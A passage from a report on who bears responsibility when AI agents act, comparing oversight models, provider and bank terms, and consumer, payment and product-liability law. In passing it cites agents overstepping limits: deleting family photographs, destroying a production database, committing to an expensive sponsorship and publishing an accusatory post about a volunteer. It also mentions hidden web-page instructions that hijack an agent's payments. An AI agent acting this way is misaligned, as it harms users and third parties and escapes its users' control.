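When the agent pays without waiting for approval and the owner watches a list of outgoing payments, the owner must still notice errors and the firm still bears the loss. But this is supervision, because the money leaves if the owner does nothing. The owner can halt the agent but cannot undo a completed payment. If the bank held all payments until six in the evening, the owner would have more time, but this would still be supervision, because a payment that nobody looked at would still go out.

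With the guarantee, the provider must notice the error, can hold the payment and covers the loss, which makes the set-up a provider-answerable service for errors like this one. The owner remains responsible for the list of suppliers and the spending limit, so the guarantee would probably not cover a payment to a fraudster whom the owner had added to the list.

The three set-ups don't include decision on request, but the provider could add it by having the agent pay routine bills and ask the owner about doubtful ones. The agent would still pay the timber merchant's bill without asking, and the owner would not have failed in any duty. The firm would probably bear the loss unless the contract said who pays when the agent doesn't ask a question it should have asked.

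A further version fits none of the classes because the provider controls detection while the user bears the loss. Suppose the provider checks for duplicates on its own servers and decides how similar two bills must be before the software holds one back. The building firm's owner sees only a monthly total and cannot change the setting, but the contract makes the firm responsible for every payment. If other customers complain that the software holds back too many genuine bills, the provider can loosen the check, and the building firm will pay for any extra duplicates that get through.

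Hydari and Muzaffar describe a related problem they call "rule debt". It builds up when an organisation's rules move out of its own managed systems and into an agent's instructions, where nobody owns, tests or keeps track of them. Here the rule might be that a new invoice number means a new bill. The firm remains responsible for the resulting decisions but cannot find out that the rule exists. The provider can repair this mismatch either by accepting the loss, which makes the product a provider-answerable service, or by showing the owner possible duplicates before payment, which returns the product to review before effect.

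### Other frameworks that start from authority or accountability

Employees can face the same mismatch. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI or automated systems at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management or in jobs that software scheduled. They found that the systems played three roles. As an assistant, the system advised clinicians, who made the decision and were responsible for it. As an arbiter, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers. As a manager, it assigned work or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

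Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases in which workers answer for outcomes that the system decides. One banker told them that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". The manager role in their study also shows a weakness in reviewing actions before they take effect. A recruiting director could formally reject the software's recommendation, but had a reason not to, saying that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The study is small, and each role appeared in only one sector, so some of the differences may come from the kind of work. It is also more about who decides and who explains than about who must notice errors.

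Yao's framework is meant for courts to use after harm has occurred, and it has three categories. In pure tool use, the person controls each step. In collaborative planning, either the agent chooses how to reach the person's goal or the person carries out the AI's advice. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. To classify the harmful step, a court would check the log to see whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk line without confirmation.

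Yao matches each category to an existing legal rule. When the agent chooses the means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, for whose methods a client is generally not liable. Drift resembles an employee abandoning the job for private purposes, which ends the employer's liability. In that case, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The timber merchant's second bill would count as collaborative planning, since the owner had asked the agent to pay bills and this looked like one. The dispute would probably depend on whether the product gave the owner a real chance to check the payment first. Yao's questions help identify where an agent departed from its instructions, but they are less useful for errors it made while following them. The framework is also based mainly on US law, and nobody has yet tested it against court decisions.

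Hydari and Muzaffar focus more on what companies will choose to sell. They predict that a task will move to an outside component when customers can check the output with little effort and responsibility for it can pass to the supplier, such as through a warranty or insurance. If checking takes a lot of effort or responsibility cannot move, the organisation will keep control of the evidence and the sign-off. On this view, suppliers are more likely to guarantee the reading of figures from an invoice than an auditor's opinion. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with examples but have not tested it, though it helps explain why provider-answerable services are rare in professional work.

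The most formal account is by Chiodo and colleagues, who use a device from the theory of computation called an oracle machine. This is an abstract computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead the machine to different outputs, and the power to stop the machine does not count. This gives three types:

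- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions. The person can halt it but cannot otherwise change the result, so the machine computes the same function whoever is watching. A route planner that offers one route to accept or ignore is an example.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks exactly one real question and the answer becomes the output, as when a driver picks from several routes. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction.
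- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance, and uses the answers as it goes. This corresponds to a Turing reduction. The planner might ask when the driver is leaving and what they are carrying, and end up suggesting the train.

By this measure, an owner who can only approve or reject each payment is doing trivial monitoring, and so is an owner who watches payments go out, ready to stop them. The formal account measures how far a person's answers shape the result. It treats requested and unrequested interventions as the same computation, although Chiodo and colleagues add that the difference matters for judging safety. The difference also matters a great deal for catching errors, because a person who must intervene without being asked has to be watching.

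The account by Chiodo and colleagues does identify human reviews that add nothing. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that lenders' heavy reliance on a credit agency's score could amount to a solely automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues say the lender appeared to make the final choice but looked only at the score, which a machine could have done. They also say that the more often a person's answers redirect the machine, the harder it becomes to work out afterwards whether the person or the machine caused the error.

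### Can a company assign responsibility by writing a sentence?

The classification has to record what the person can see and do as well as what the contract requires. Otherwise, a company could change its product's class just by adding "the user must check all outputs" to its terms. If the terms require the owner of the building firm to check every payment but the owner sees only a monthly total, the product does not offer review before effect.

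The operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a clear written assignment. Chiodo and colleagues report that she was supposed to hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake without touching either, because contact would switch off the self-driving system. She had gone 19 minutes with nothing to do. The car's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly a human reaction time. She was looking down, and a more attentive operator might have seen Herzberg without a warning. But an assignment that depends on perfect attention during long idle periods is a poor way to catch errors.

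Mao and colleagues offer a method for finding such problems before release. An analyst records how often people can intervene in a system and how much of its reasoning they can see, then compares this with each person's authority and tasks. In the law firm example, the paralegal has the authority to approve a clause but lacks the evidence to judge it. The senior lawyer oversees the process but has no clear way to take charge of what the assistant does. The analyst turns each gap into a requirement for the product. In a trial against an existing method, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores on six of seven measures. However, most participants were students, and the trial did not examine whether reviewers later caught more errors.

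A user can also take on responsibility by changing a setting. Yao argues that users who switch on an autonomous mode may deserve more of the blame if they understood and accepted a specific risk. But Yao doesn't think a general setting such as "send replies autonomously" should excuse a product that invents and sends damaging claims about someone.

### Does capability still decide what is realistic?

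A system's capability limits which classes are available, but the organisation can choose among them. According to *Separating Capability from Permission*, ExxonMobil's data-repair system could either carry out repairs under supervision or only recommend them to staff, and the company could switch between the two without reassessing what the system can do.

Some classes require more of the agent than others. Review before effect can work with a fairly unreliable agent if checking its drafts takes less effort than doing the work. In a provider-answerable service, errors must be rare or cheap enough for the provider to cover them at a price customers will pay. Decision on request has the most specific requirement, because the agent must recognise when it may be wrong, and it can be poor at this even if it is very good at reading invoices.

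Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the weakness. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, and cite Feng and colleagues' argument that evaluators should measure how much user involvement an agent requests. For this classification, evaluators would also need to know whether the agent asks at the right moments. An agent that asked the building firm's owner about ten genuine bills a month but paid the timber merchant twice without asking would look suitably cautious if evaluators only counted its questions.

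## What do the terms of service of AI agents make the user responsible for?

The terms of service that a user accepts when signing up for an agent determine who has agreed to review its work and who pays if nobody does. Whether anyone can review the work before it takes effect depends on the agent's settings. Under the terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and several large American banks had in force in late 2026, the user is almost always responsible for an agent's actions. The contracts differ more in what the user must check, when they must check it, and how much the company will pay when something goes wrong.

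### From checking answers to checking actions

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, cover Claude.ai and the Claude Pro subscription, even when a firm uses them. The terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data, and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also guarantees that directing Claude to take an action will not break the law. Users accept that actions may not "operate as you intended", and agree that they should not rely on any output or action "without independently confirming their accuracy".

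Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), in the version for European consumers that took effect in May 2024, made users responsible for their prompts and told them to confirm outputs, but did not mention actions. By October 2025, the company had added actions to the same sentence.

The sentence suits text better than actions. Someone who receives a draft letter can check a date in it before deciding whether to send it. An action may already have changed something before the user can check it, unless the product has an approval step, which the terms don't guarantee. "Accuracy" is also an awkward test for an action. When the building firm's agent pays the timber merchant's second bill, it sends the amount on the invoice to the right account. The payment matches the invoice, but it is still a mistake because the firm had already paid.

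Some terms forbid certain uses even if the user checks the output. Anthropic forbids users to rely on Claude's outputs or actions to buy or sell securities. OpenAI forbids using output about a person to make decisions that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as decisions about credit, housing or employment.

### OpenAI's separate rules for agents

That ban comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, which cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals outside Europe. The terms also require users to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability, with human review "as appropriate", before using or sharing it. On paper, this review comes before any effect, because the output does nothing until the user acts on it.

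OpenAI's separate *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, cover agents in a short section on "dots and related agentic features". The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares. The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing its actions and communications. If the agent buys things, the user is responsible for the transactions, and must give it purchase guidance, monitor the accounts it uses, and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider.

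OpenAI added this section in the autumn of 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, had recorded it by 17 October and lists it after a change dated 11 September. In its automated summary, ConductAtlas says that users must monitor the agent's actions and are liable for its transactions. OpenAI's own wording is looser. OpenAI asks users to monitor their accounts and review the agent's actions, but doesn't specify when the review must happen, so a user could review the actions by reading the agent's log every evening, without monitoring the agent as it acts.

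Anthropic's standard is uniform, and on its face it applies equally to renaming a file and paying a supplier. OpenAI's varies with the stakes, which is closer to how people supervise assistants and contractors, but it is harder for users to know in advance whether they have met it. Checking the log each evening might be enough for an agent that books restaurant tables but not for one that pays suppliers, and the user may learn that the checks were inadequate only after a loss.

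ChatGPT can also act through apps that connect it to other companies' services, for example to request a restaurant reservation. OpenAI makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take using apps, and tells them, in capitals, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. A user who connects an agent to email, a calendar, an accounting package and a shop has four more sets of terms to read, and each may have its own clause about who is responsible for what the agent does there.

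### Companies that build on someone else's model

OpenAI lets users make and share customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Under the Service terms, the person who builds a GPT is solely responsible, as between the builder and OpenAI, for its configuration and for any output based on it. OpenAI advises people to use other people's GPTs only if they know and trust them.

Anthropic goes further by requiring some deployers to include human oversight. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November 2026, applies to everyone from individual subscribers to the end users of products built on Claude, with additional requirements for high-risk uses and guidelines for agents. In the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the high-risk rules covered legal, financial and employment-related uses and called for safeguards such as "human-in-the-loop oversight" and telling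 people they are dealing with AI. Those rules applied only when consumers saw the output, not to uses between businesses. The automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* says that the November version requires review by a qualified person and lists a wider set of areas, including insurance, housing, education and physical actions.

Anthropic does not become the reviewer under either set of terms, but these rules affect the product's design in a way the consumer terms don't. A company that uses Claude to recommend loans to the public has to arrange for someone to review the recommendations, whereas a subscriber only has to be told to check Claude's output.

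### How much the provider will pay

A liability cap is the most that a company agrees to pay a customer, however large the loss. Anthropic's American consumer terms exclude liability for all damages, including direct ones, as far as the law allows. They cap any remaining liability at $100 or what the user paid in the six months before the loss, whichever is greater. OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits or data, and caps the rest at $100 or twelve months' fees for the service involved, whichever is greater.

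For someone paying $20 a month, the caps would be $120 and $240. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a Davos sponsorship that cost more than a hundred times either amount. Even a duplicate invoice for a single load of timber would probably exceed both caps.

The terms may also include an indemnity, which is the user's promise to cover the provider's losses and legal costs. Under Anthropic's American terms, users indemnify the company for claims arising from their use of the service or its actions, with no exception for cases where the agent departed from its instructions. If the building firm's agent emailed the timber merchant a false accusation of fraud, and the merchant sued Anthropic, the firm could have to pay Anthropic's lawyers' fees on top of any claim against the firm itself. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, and only for third-party claims.

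European consumers have the same checking duties but better protection from loss. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland caps the company's liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater. The cap doesn't apply to death or personal injury caused by the company's negligence, to fraud, or to anything else the law doesn't allow it to limit, including the consumer's right to a service of satisfactory quality. This version also omits the broad user indemnity, although a user whose account Anthropic closes for a serious breach may still be responsible for the company's losses.

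OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the United Kingdom, give consumers more protection. OpenAI promises to provide its services with reasonable skill and care, and it accepts responsibility for losses it causes by breaching the terms and for those that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. The terms set no fixed cap on this liability for private use. An agent buying the wrong thing seems foreseeable, but the user would still have to show that OpenAI, rather than a vague instruction, caused the loss.

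The owner of a small firm gets few of these consumer remedies. Anthropic's European consumer terms forbid business use and exclude liability for lost business or profit. OpenAI allows business use of consumer accounts, but an addendum restores the American cap on liability and the business indemnity. An owner who tries out an invoice agent on a personal account may therefore have accepted a consumer's duty to check its output without getting the remedies.

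How far courts will enforce any of these limits depends on consumer and contract law, as the terms themselves acknowledge.

### The banks' side of the transaction

An agent that pays bills also operates under the bank's terms. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The next month, several large banks revised their agreements.

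Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns customers that requests submitted through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers also have responsibilities for managing the tool's access, and the bank may block tools altogether. The change took effect on 24 November, and customers agreed to it by continuing to use online banking after that date.

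The agreement is firmer than the notice. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new section under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank need not verify those instructions further, and customers are solely responsible for monitoring their agents, which they use at their own risk. The section covers personal and business banking, which together have about 70 million digital customers.

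Wells Fargo already applied much the same rule to people. Under the previous version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective 21 May, a customer who gave a relative or bookkeeper access to an account had authorised every transaction that person made, including those "you did not want or intend". The customer was also solely responsible for supervising that person. From that point of view, the November change only adds software to the helpers whose mistakes the account holder is responsible for.

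The comparison is partly fair, but a bookkeeper's access is easier to limit. Under the May agreement, each delegate needs a separate username and password, and the bank may offer tools to restrict what a delegate can do, for example to viewing balances. An agent that logs in with the customer's own password can do whatever the customer can.

Users can also remain responsible for an agent's transactions after they decide to end its access. Wells Fargo's May agreement treats a delegate's transactions as authorised until the customer has told the bank that the authority is over and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a similar position as largely settled for anyone who gives their credentials to a third party, "human or AI". Under that position, the user is responsible for the transactions that follow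 unless the bank had notice of the revocation or breached its own security procedures. Deleting the agent's app would not give the bank that notice. Telling the bank in writing and keeping a dated copy would help a customer who later disputes a payment, because it may otherwise be hard to show when the authority ended.

Other banks have adopted similar terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, describes new terms at Citi under which any action by an outside agent with account access counts as the customer's own, even if someone has hacked the agent. It adds that PNC and Citizens had made similar changes, following JPMorgan and Bank of America.

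The rule on hacking leaves the customer in the weakest position. A customer who watches an agent's payments has some chance of spotting a duplicate, but if an attacker steals login details from the agent provider's servers, the customer sees no sign of it until money is missing. The provider is better placed to detect the break-in, and the bank to detect an unusual transfer, yet the customer bears the loss. The same mismatch put one version of the invoice agent outside all four classes.

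### Which class each contract produces

The table lists what each contract requires of the user. The class in the last column also depends on whether the product waits for approval.

| Document | What the user must check | When | Who bears the loss | Resulting class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, American consumer terms, 8 October 2025 | Every output and action | Before relying on it | User, above the greater of six months' fees and $100 | Review before effect if the product waits for approval; otherwise supervision |
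| Anthropic, European consumer terms, 8 October 2025 | Every output and action | Before relying on it | User, above the greater of six months' fees and €100, with legal exceptions | As above |
| OpenAI, Terms of Use, 1 January 2026 | Output | Before using or sharing it | User, above the greater of twelve months' fees and $100 | Review before effect |
| OpenAI, European terms, private use | Output | Before using or sharing it | OpenAI, for losses it causes by breach or that were foreseeable; otherwise user | Review before effect |
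| OpenAI, Service terms on agents, 13 November 2026 | Actions, communications and accounts | No set time, but payment errors promptly | User | Supervision, unless the user requires approvals |
| Wells Fargo, online agreement, 24 November 2026 | What the agent does in the account | As long as it has access | Customer | Supervision |

None of these contracts makes the provider, rather than the user, responsible for the agent's work. OpenAI's European terms come closest, since they make the company liable for some losses, but the user still has to check the work.

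The terms also leave out decision on request. Nothing in OpenAI's agent section makes the provider liable when its agent fails to ask a question it should have asked. Under the contract, a user who relied on the agent to ask has failed to supervise it. The section also makes the user responsible for setting appropriate limits, so a provider could argue that the user gave the agent too much authority.

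The contracts can also combine to leave the owner with the loss. Suppose the building firm in the invoice example used a dot to pay its bills from a Wells Fargo account, and the dot paid the timber merchant twice. OpenAI's terms direct the owner to raise the error promptly with the bank. Wells Fargo's terms allow the bank to treat the payment as the owner's own instruction, in which case there is no unauthorised payment to reverse. OpenAI's terms also make the owner responsible for the transaction and cap any claim against OpenAI that survives. Each company has a plausible reason to place responsibility elsewhere, because the bank did not choose the agent and OpenAI does not control the bank's payment system. But the owner has no contract that assigns the loss to anyone else, and would be left asking the timber merchant for a refund.

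A role defined by responsibility can go out of date, just as a capability label can. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI wrote a new section on agents, Anthropic revised its usage policy, and several banks changed their rules. The firm's owner could have used the same agent with the same settings throughout and still ended up with different duties. A buyer who classifies a product by its contract therefore needs to record the contract's date.

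### What providers do promise

Providers make firmer promises to business customers, but about a different kind of error. Under its Service terms, OpenAI indemnifies customers of its API (which developers use to build on its models) and its Enterprise plans against third-party claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. If an agent put a copyrighted photo in a brochure and the photographer sued, OpenAI could have to cover the claim. The indemnity would not apply if the agent's mistake was sending the brochure to the wrong thousand people.

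Even with this promise, the customer has some checking to do. It doesn't apply if the customer or its users knew, or *should have known*, that the output was likely to infringe, or if they ignored or switched off relevant citation and filtering features. Nor does it apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products, or to trademark claims over use in trade or commerce. OpenAI also excludes services in preview or beta, and a feature that creates synthetic voices from text. Companies often release new agent features as previews, so customers may have the least cover while they are still learning what can go wrong.

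OpenAI's copyright indemnity shows that a provider can accept liability for what its model produces. OpenAI takes on this risk, with exclusions for careless customers, even though it cannot inspect each output before a customer uses it, just as it cannot inspect each payment. A similar promise for agent errors might cover a duplicate payment unless the owner had switched off a warning about duplicates. Such a promise is harder to make partly because agent errors are far more varied than infringement claims and often depend on facts that only the customer knows, such as whether a second delivery of timber had arrived.

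### The duty to check and the promise of independence

Companies promote agents mainly by describing how much they do without help. In OpenAI's definition, quoted earlier, agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's consumer terms make it the customer's job to confirm the results independently. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced its new usage policy that October, explained that Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work" over the past year. The company's consumer terms from a year earlier still told users to confirm every action.

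The banks' terms show a similar tension. Wells Fargo promotes Fargo, its AI assistant, as "reducing friction and saving time" on tasks such as paying bills, but the November notice makes customers responsible for the actions of people they allow into their accounts, including actions taken through the bank's own AI tools. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna*, a report in the Swedish business press, that several of the largest American banks tightened their terms on outside agents while building their own assistants. They may have done so to protect customers from insecure software or to protect their own products from competition, and the terms alone are not enough to tell which.

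The advertising and the contracts are technically compatible, because an agent can do a task alone and a person can check it afterwards, as managers do with staff. But checking uses up some of the time the agent is supposed to save, and how much depends on the task. Confirming that an agent booked the right train takes a few seconds. To confirm that a bill is not a duplicate, the building firm's owner has to search the earlier invoices, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Experiments, rather than contracts, can show whether people can keep up such checks over weeks of mostly correct payments. The time needed for checking belongs in the price comparison, but a subscription page that lists only the monthly fee leaves it out.

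## When does the law override those terms?

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI's terms can limit what the owner of the building firm may claim from OpenAI, but they don't limit what someone defamed by the owner's agent may claim from the owner. The law therefore has to cover three relationships: between a user and the provider, between a user and the outsiders the agent deals with or harms, and between a business that deploys an agent and its customers. Terms of service govern only the first, and consumer law can override some of those terms.

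### How far a provider can disclaim

In the EU, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights at the consumer's expense. Unfair terms do not bind the consumer. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately exclude a consumer's rights when a business performs badly.

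A second law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, gives consumers rights that a contract cannot remove. A digital service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect of its type, and the provider's advertising helps determine what they can expect. A provider that promotes its agent as working independently may therefore raise the standard the agent has to meet. To lower that standard, the provider must tell the consumer about a particular shortcoming and get the consumer to accept it expressly and separately. Anthropic's general warning that actions may not "operate as you intended" probably isn't specific enough.

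The 2019 directive is less useful for recovering money an agent wastes. If every agent on the market occasionally pays a bill twice, one duplicate payment may not show that a service falls below what people can reasonably expect. The directive's remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. Compensation for further losses depends on each country's law.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 works similarly. A business that sells digital content to consumers must make sure it is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, and cannot contract out of that liability. A business that sells them a service must use reasonable care and skill, and cannot cap its liability below the price paid. A higher cap must pass a fairness test. The Act does not mention agents, and a subscription to one has features of both digital content and a service. The Act also provides a remedy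 when digital content damages a consumer's other files and reasonable care would have prevented the damage. That might have helped the user whose family photographs disappeared while Claude Cowork was tidying, if UK law had applied.

The owner of the building firm is not a consumer when paying the firm's bills. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can still refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in another business's standard terms, but generally only if UK law governs the contract.

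American users have weaker protection because the United States has no general statute on unfair terms. A court can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, but usually only if the customer had no real choice and the term is very harsh. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted for sales of goods, a seller can disclaim the usual warranties in conspicuous wording. The code presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. Whether the code applies to software subscriptions is debatable. A $100 cap is therefore more likely to survive in an American court than in a European one.

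### When an agent spends from an American bank account

US law protects consumers more firmly against unauthorised electronic payments. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a consumer is liable for at most $50 of a thief's transfers if they report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the consumer doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that lists it, the limit may not apply to later transfers. The Act also voids any agreement that waives these rights, including a bank's terms.

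However, the protection covers only transfers that someone else made without authority, and it usually doesn't apply if the consumer gave that person an "access device". The text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines this as "a card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account". A customer who gives a cousin a banking password to pay the rent is therefore liable if the cousin also buys a television. The customer remains liable for the cousin's transfers until they tell the bank that the cousin is no longer authorized, as under Wells Fargo's terms for delegates.

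It is less certain whether an AI agent is in the cousin's position. Goodwin applies the same rule to agents and presumes a payment is authorised even if the agent "acts outside the scope of what the consumer intended". Backbase, which sells banking software, considers it unresolved whether an agent counts as an authorised delegate as a person would. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software on its own doesn't fit. But this probably doesn't help the customer, because the duplicate payment counts as authorised either way. If the agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment, and if the agent's provider is the relevant person, the customer gave that provider access.

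The uncertainty matters more when someone attacks the agent. Citi's new terms treat an agent's actions as the customer's own even if someone has hacked it. But if a thief copies a password from the agent provider's servers and logs in, the customer never gave the thief access. In 2021 guidance, the CFPB treated transfers by a hacker who had obtained the customer's details from a third party as unauthorised, and the bank's contract cannot take that protection away. The customer's position is weaker if the attacker tricks the agent with a hidden instruction on a web page, because the agent then makes the payment using access that the customer gave it.

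Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the building firm can't use it. Under the states' rules for business payments, an order generally counts as the customer's if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure the customer had agreed to. An agent using the owner's password would normally pass that check. The owner's best claim is probably against the timber merchant, because the law generally lets someone who has paid a debt twice by mistake recover the second payment.

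### Product liability and the losses it leaves out

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a contract cannot exclude this liability.

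The directive also makes claims against makers of complex systems easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A claimant may therefore not have to reconstruct why a model took a particular action.

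The main obstacle for users of agents is the type of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses are outside the directive. This has odd results when applied to the incidents described earlier:

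| Loss | Would the directive cover this kind of loss? |
|---|---|
| About 15 years of family photographs deleted while an agent tidied a desktop | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| The PocketOS production database | No, because it was business data |
| Sebastian Heyneman's Davos sponsorship | No, because the loss was purely financial |
| The building firm's duplicate payment | No, because the loss was purely financial and the claimant is a business |

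Even the owner of the photographs would have to show that the product was defective and that it was placed on the market late enough for the directive to apply. That date may be hard to establish for a cloud service if the provider replaces the underlying model every few months. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to bring claims based on a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. People who suffer financial losses must therefore rely mainly on contract law and their own country's negligence rules.

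### When an agent makes a bad deal with someone else

The law of electronic contracts mostly holds users to the deals their software makes. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did, and a program's act counts as the act of the person using it.

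In Luitel's example, an agent buys a shirt against the user's instructions. The retailer receives an ordinary order and has no reason to suspect a mistake. Treating the order as the user's protects the retailer, which can't see what the user told the agent. The user may have a complaint against the agent's provider, but that doesn't by itself cancel the sale.

The 1999 Act has a rule for errors, but it was written for people dealing with a shop's machine. A person who types "100" instead of "10" can cancel if the machine gave no chance to correct the mistake and the person promptly reports it and returns the goods. The rule covers an error "made by the individual", so it does not obviously cover an error made by that person's software. If it doesn't, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which usually lets one party out of a deal only if the other knew or should have known about the mistake,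 or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

A 2020 decision by Singapore's Court of Appeal, *Quoine v B2C2*, shows how hard it can be to prove what the other party knew. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but a majority of the court held that it had no right to do so and that the contracts were not void for mistake. Since the program could not know anything, the judges examined what its programmer knew when he wrote it. He had not anticipated trades based on such a mistake. That program followed fixed rules, whereas a modern agent may choose a deal that its programmer never considered.

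UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, addressed this in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. The other party may not rely on the action if this person could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A supplier that receives an order for 10,000 hinges from a firm that always buys ten might have to check, but the shirt retailer would not. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

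European and British shoppers often have a simpler remedy, because they can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. A user whose agent bought the wrong shirt could therefore return it. The right has exceptions for goods that spoil quickly and for passenger transport, so it would not normally help with Operator's eggs or the plane ticket bought for the Japanese cheesecake.

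A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent deal with a business. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* describes a preliminary injunction that Amazon won in March 2026 against Perplexity, the maker of a shopping agent. The federal court found that the agent may have broken US hacking law by entering Amazon's site against the company's express ban, even though users had authorised the agent. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a user cannot consent on the business's behalf.

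### "The AI did it by itself"

People harmed by an agent often have no contract with anyone involved. If they sue, California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

After a volunteer rejected an agent's code, the agent accused him of discrimination in a blog post. If he sued in California, AB 316 would prevent the developer who ran the agent from arguing in defence that it had acted alone. The volunteer would still have to prove defamation, including the required degree of fault, which could be difficult because the developer had apparently not read the post before it was published. The developer could also still use other defences, such as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. AB 316 prevents a user and a provider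 from both blaming the software, but it does not determine how they should share the loss.

### A business and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility to its customers concerns a simple chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

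In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's untrue statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another.

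The tribunal therefore rejected the idea that Moffatt should have caught the error, even though the correct rule was one click away. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision has little precedential weight because the tribunal is an online body for small claims whose decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms without supplying the relevant part, so the tribunal could not decide whether better terms would have protected the airline.

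A regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result two weeks later. A business-information service had used software to process official notices, and the software wrongly reported that a company was due for deletion from the register for lack of assets. The service argued that it had played no part because the process was fully automated. The court held it responsible because it had chosen to use the software to publish the information. The company was not a customer of the service and had not agreed to its terms.

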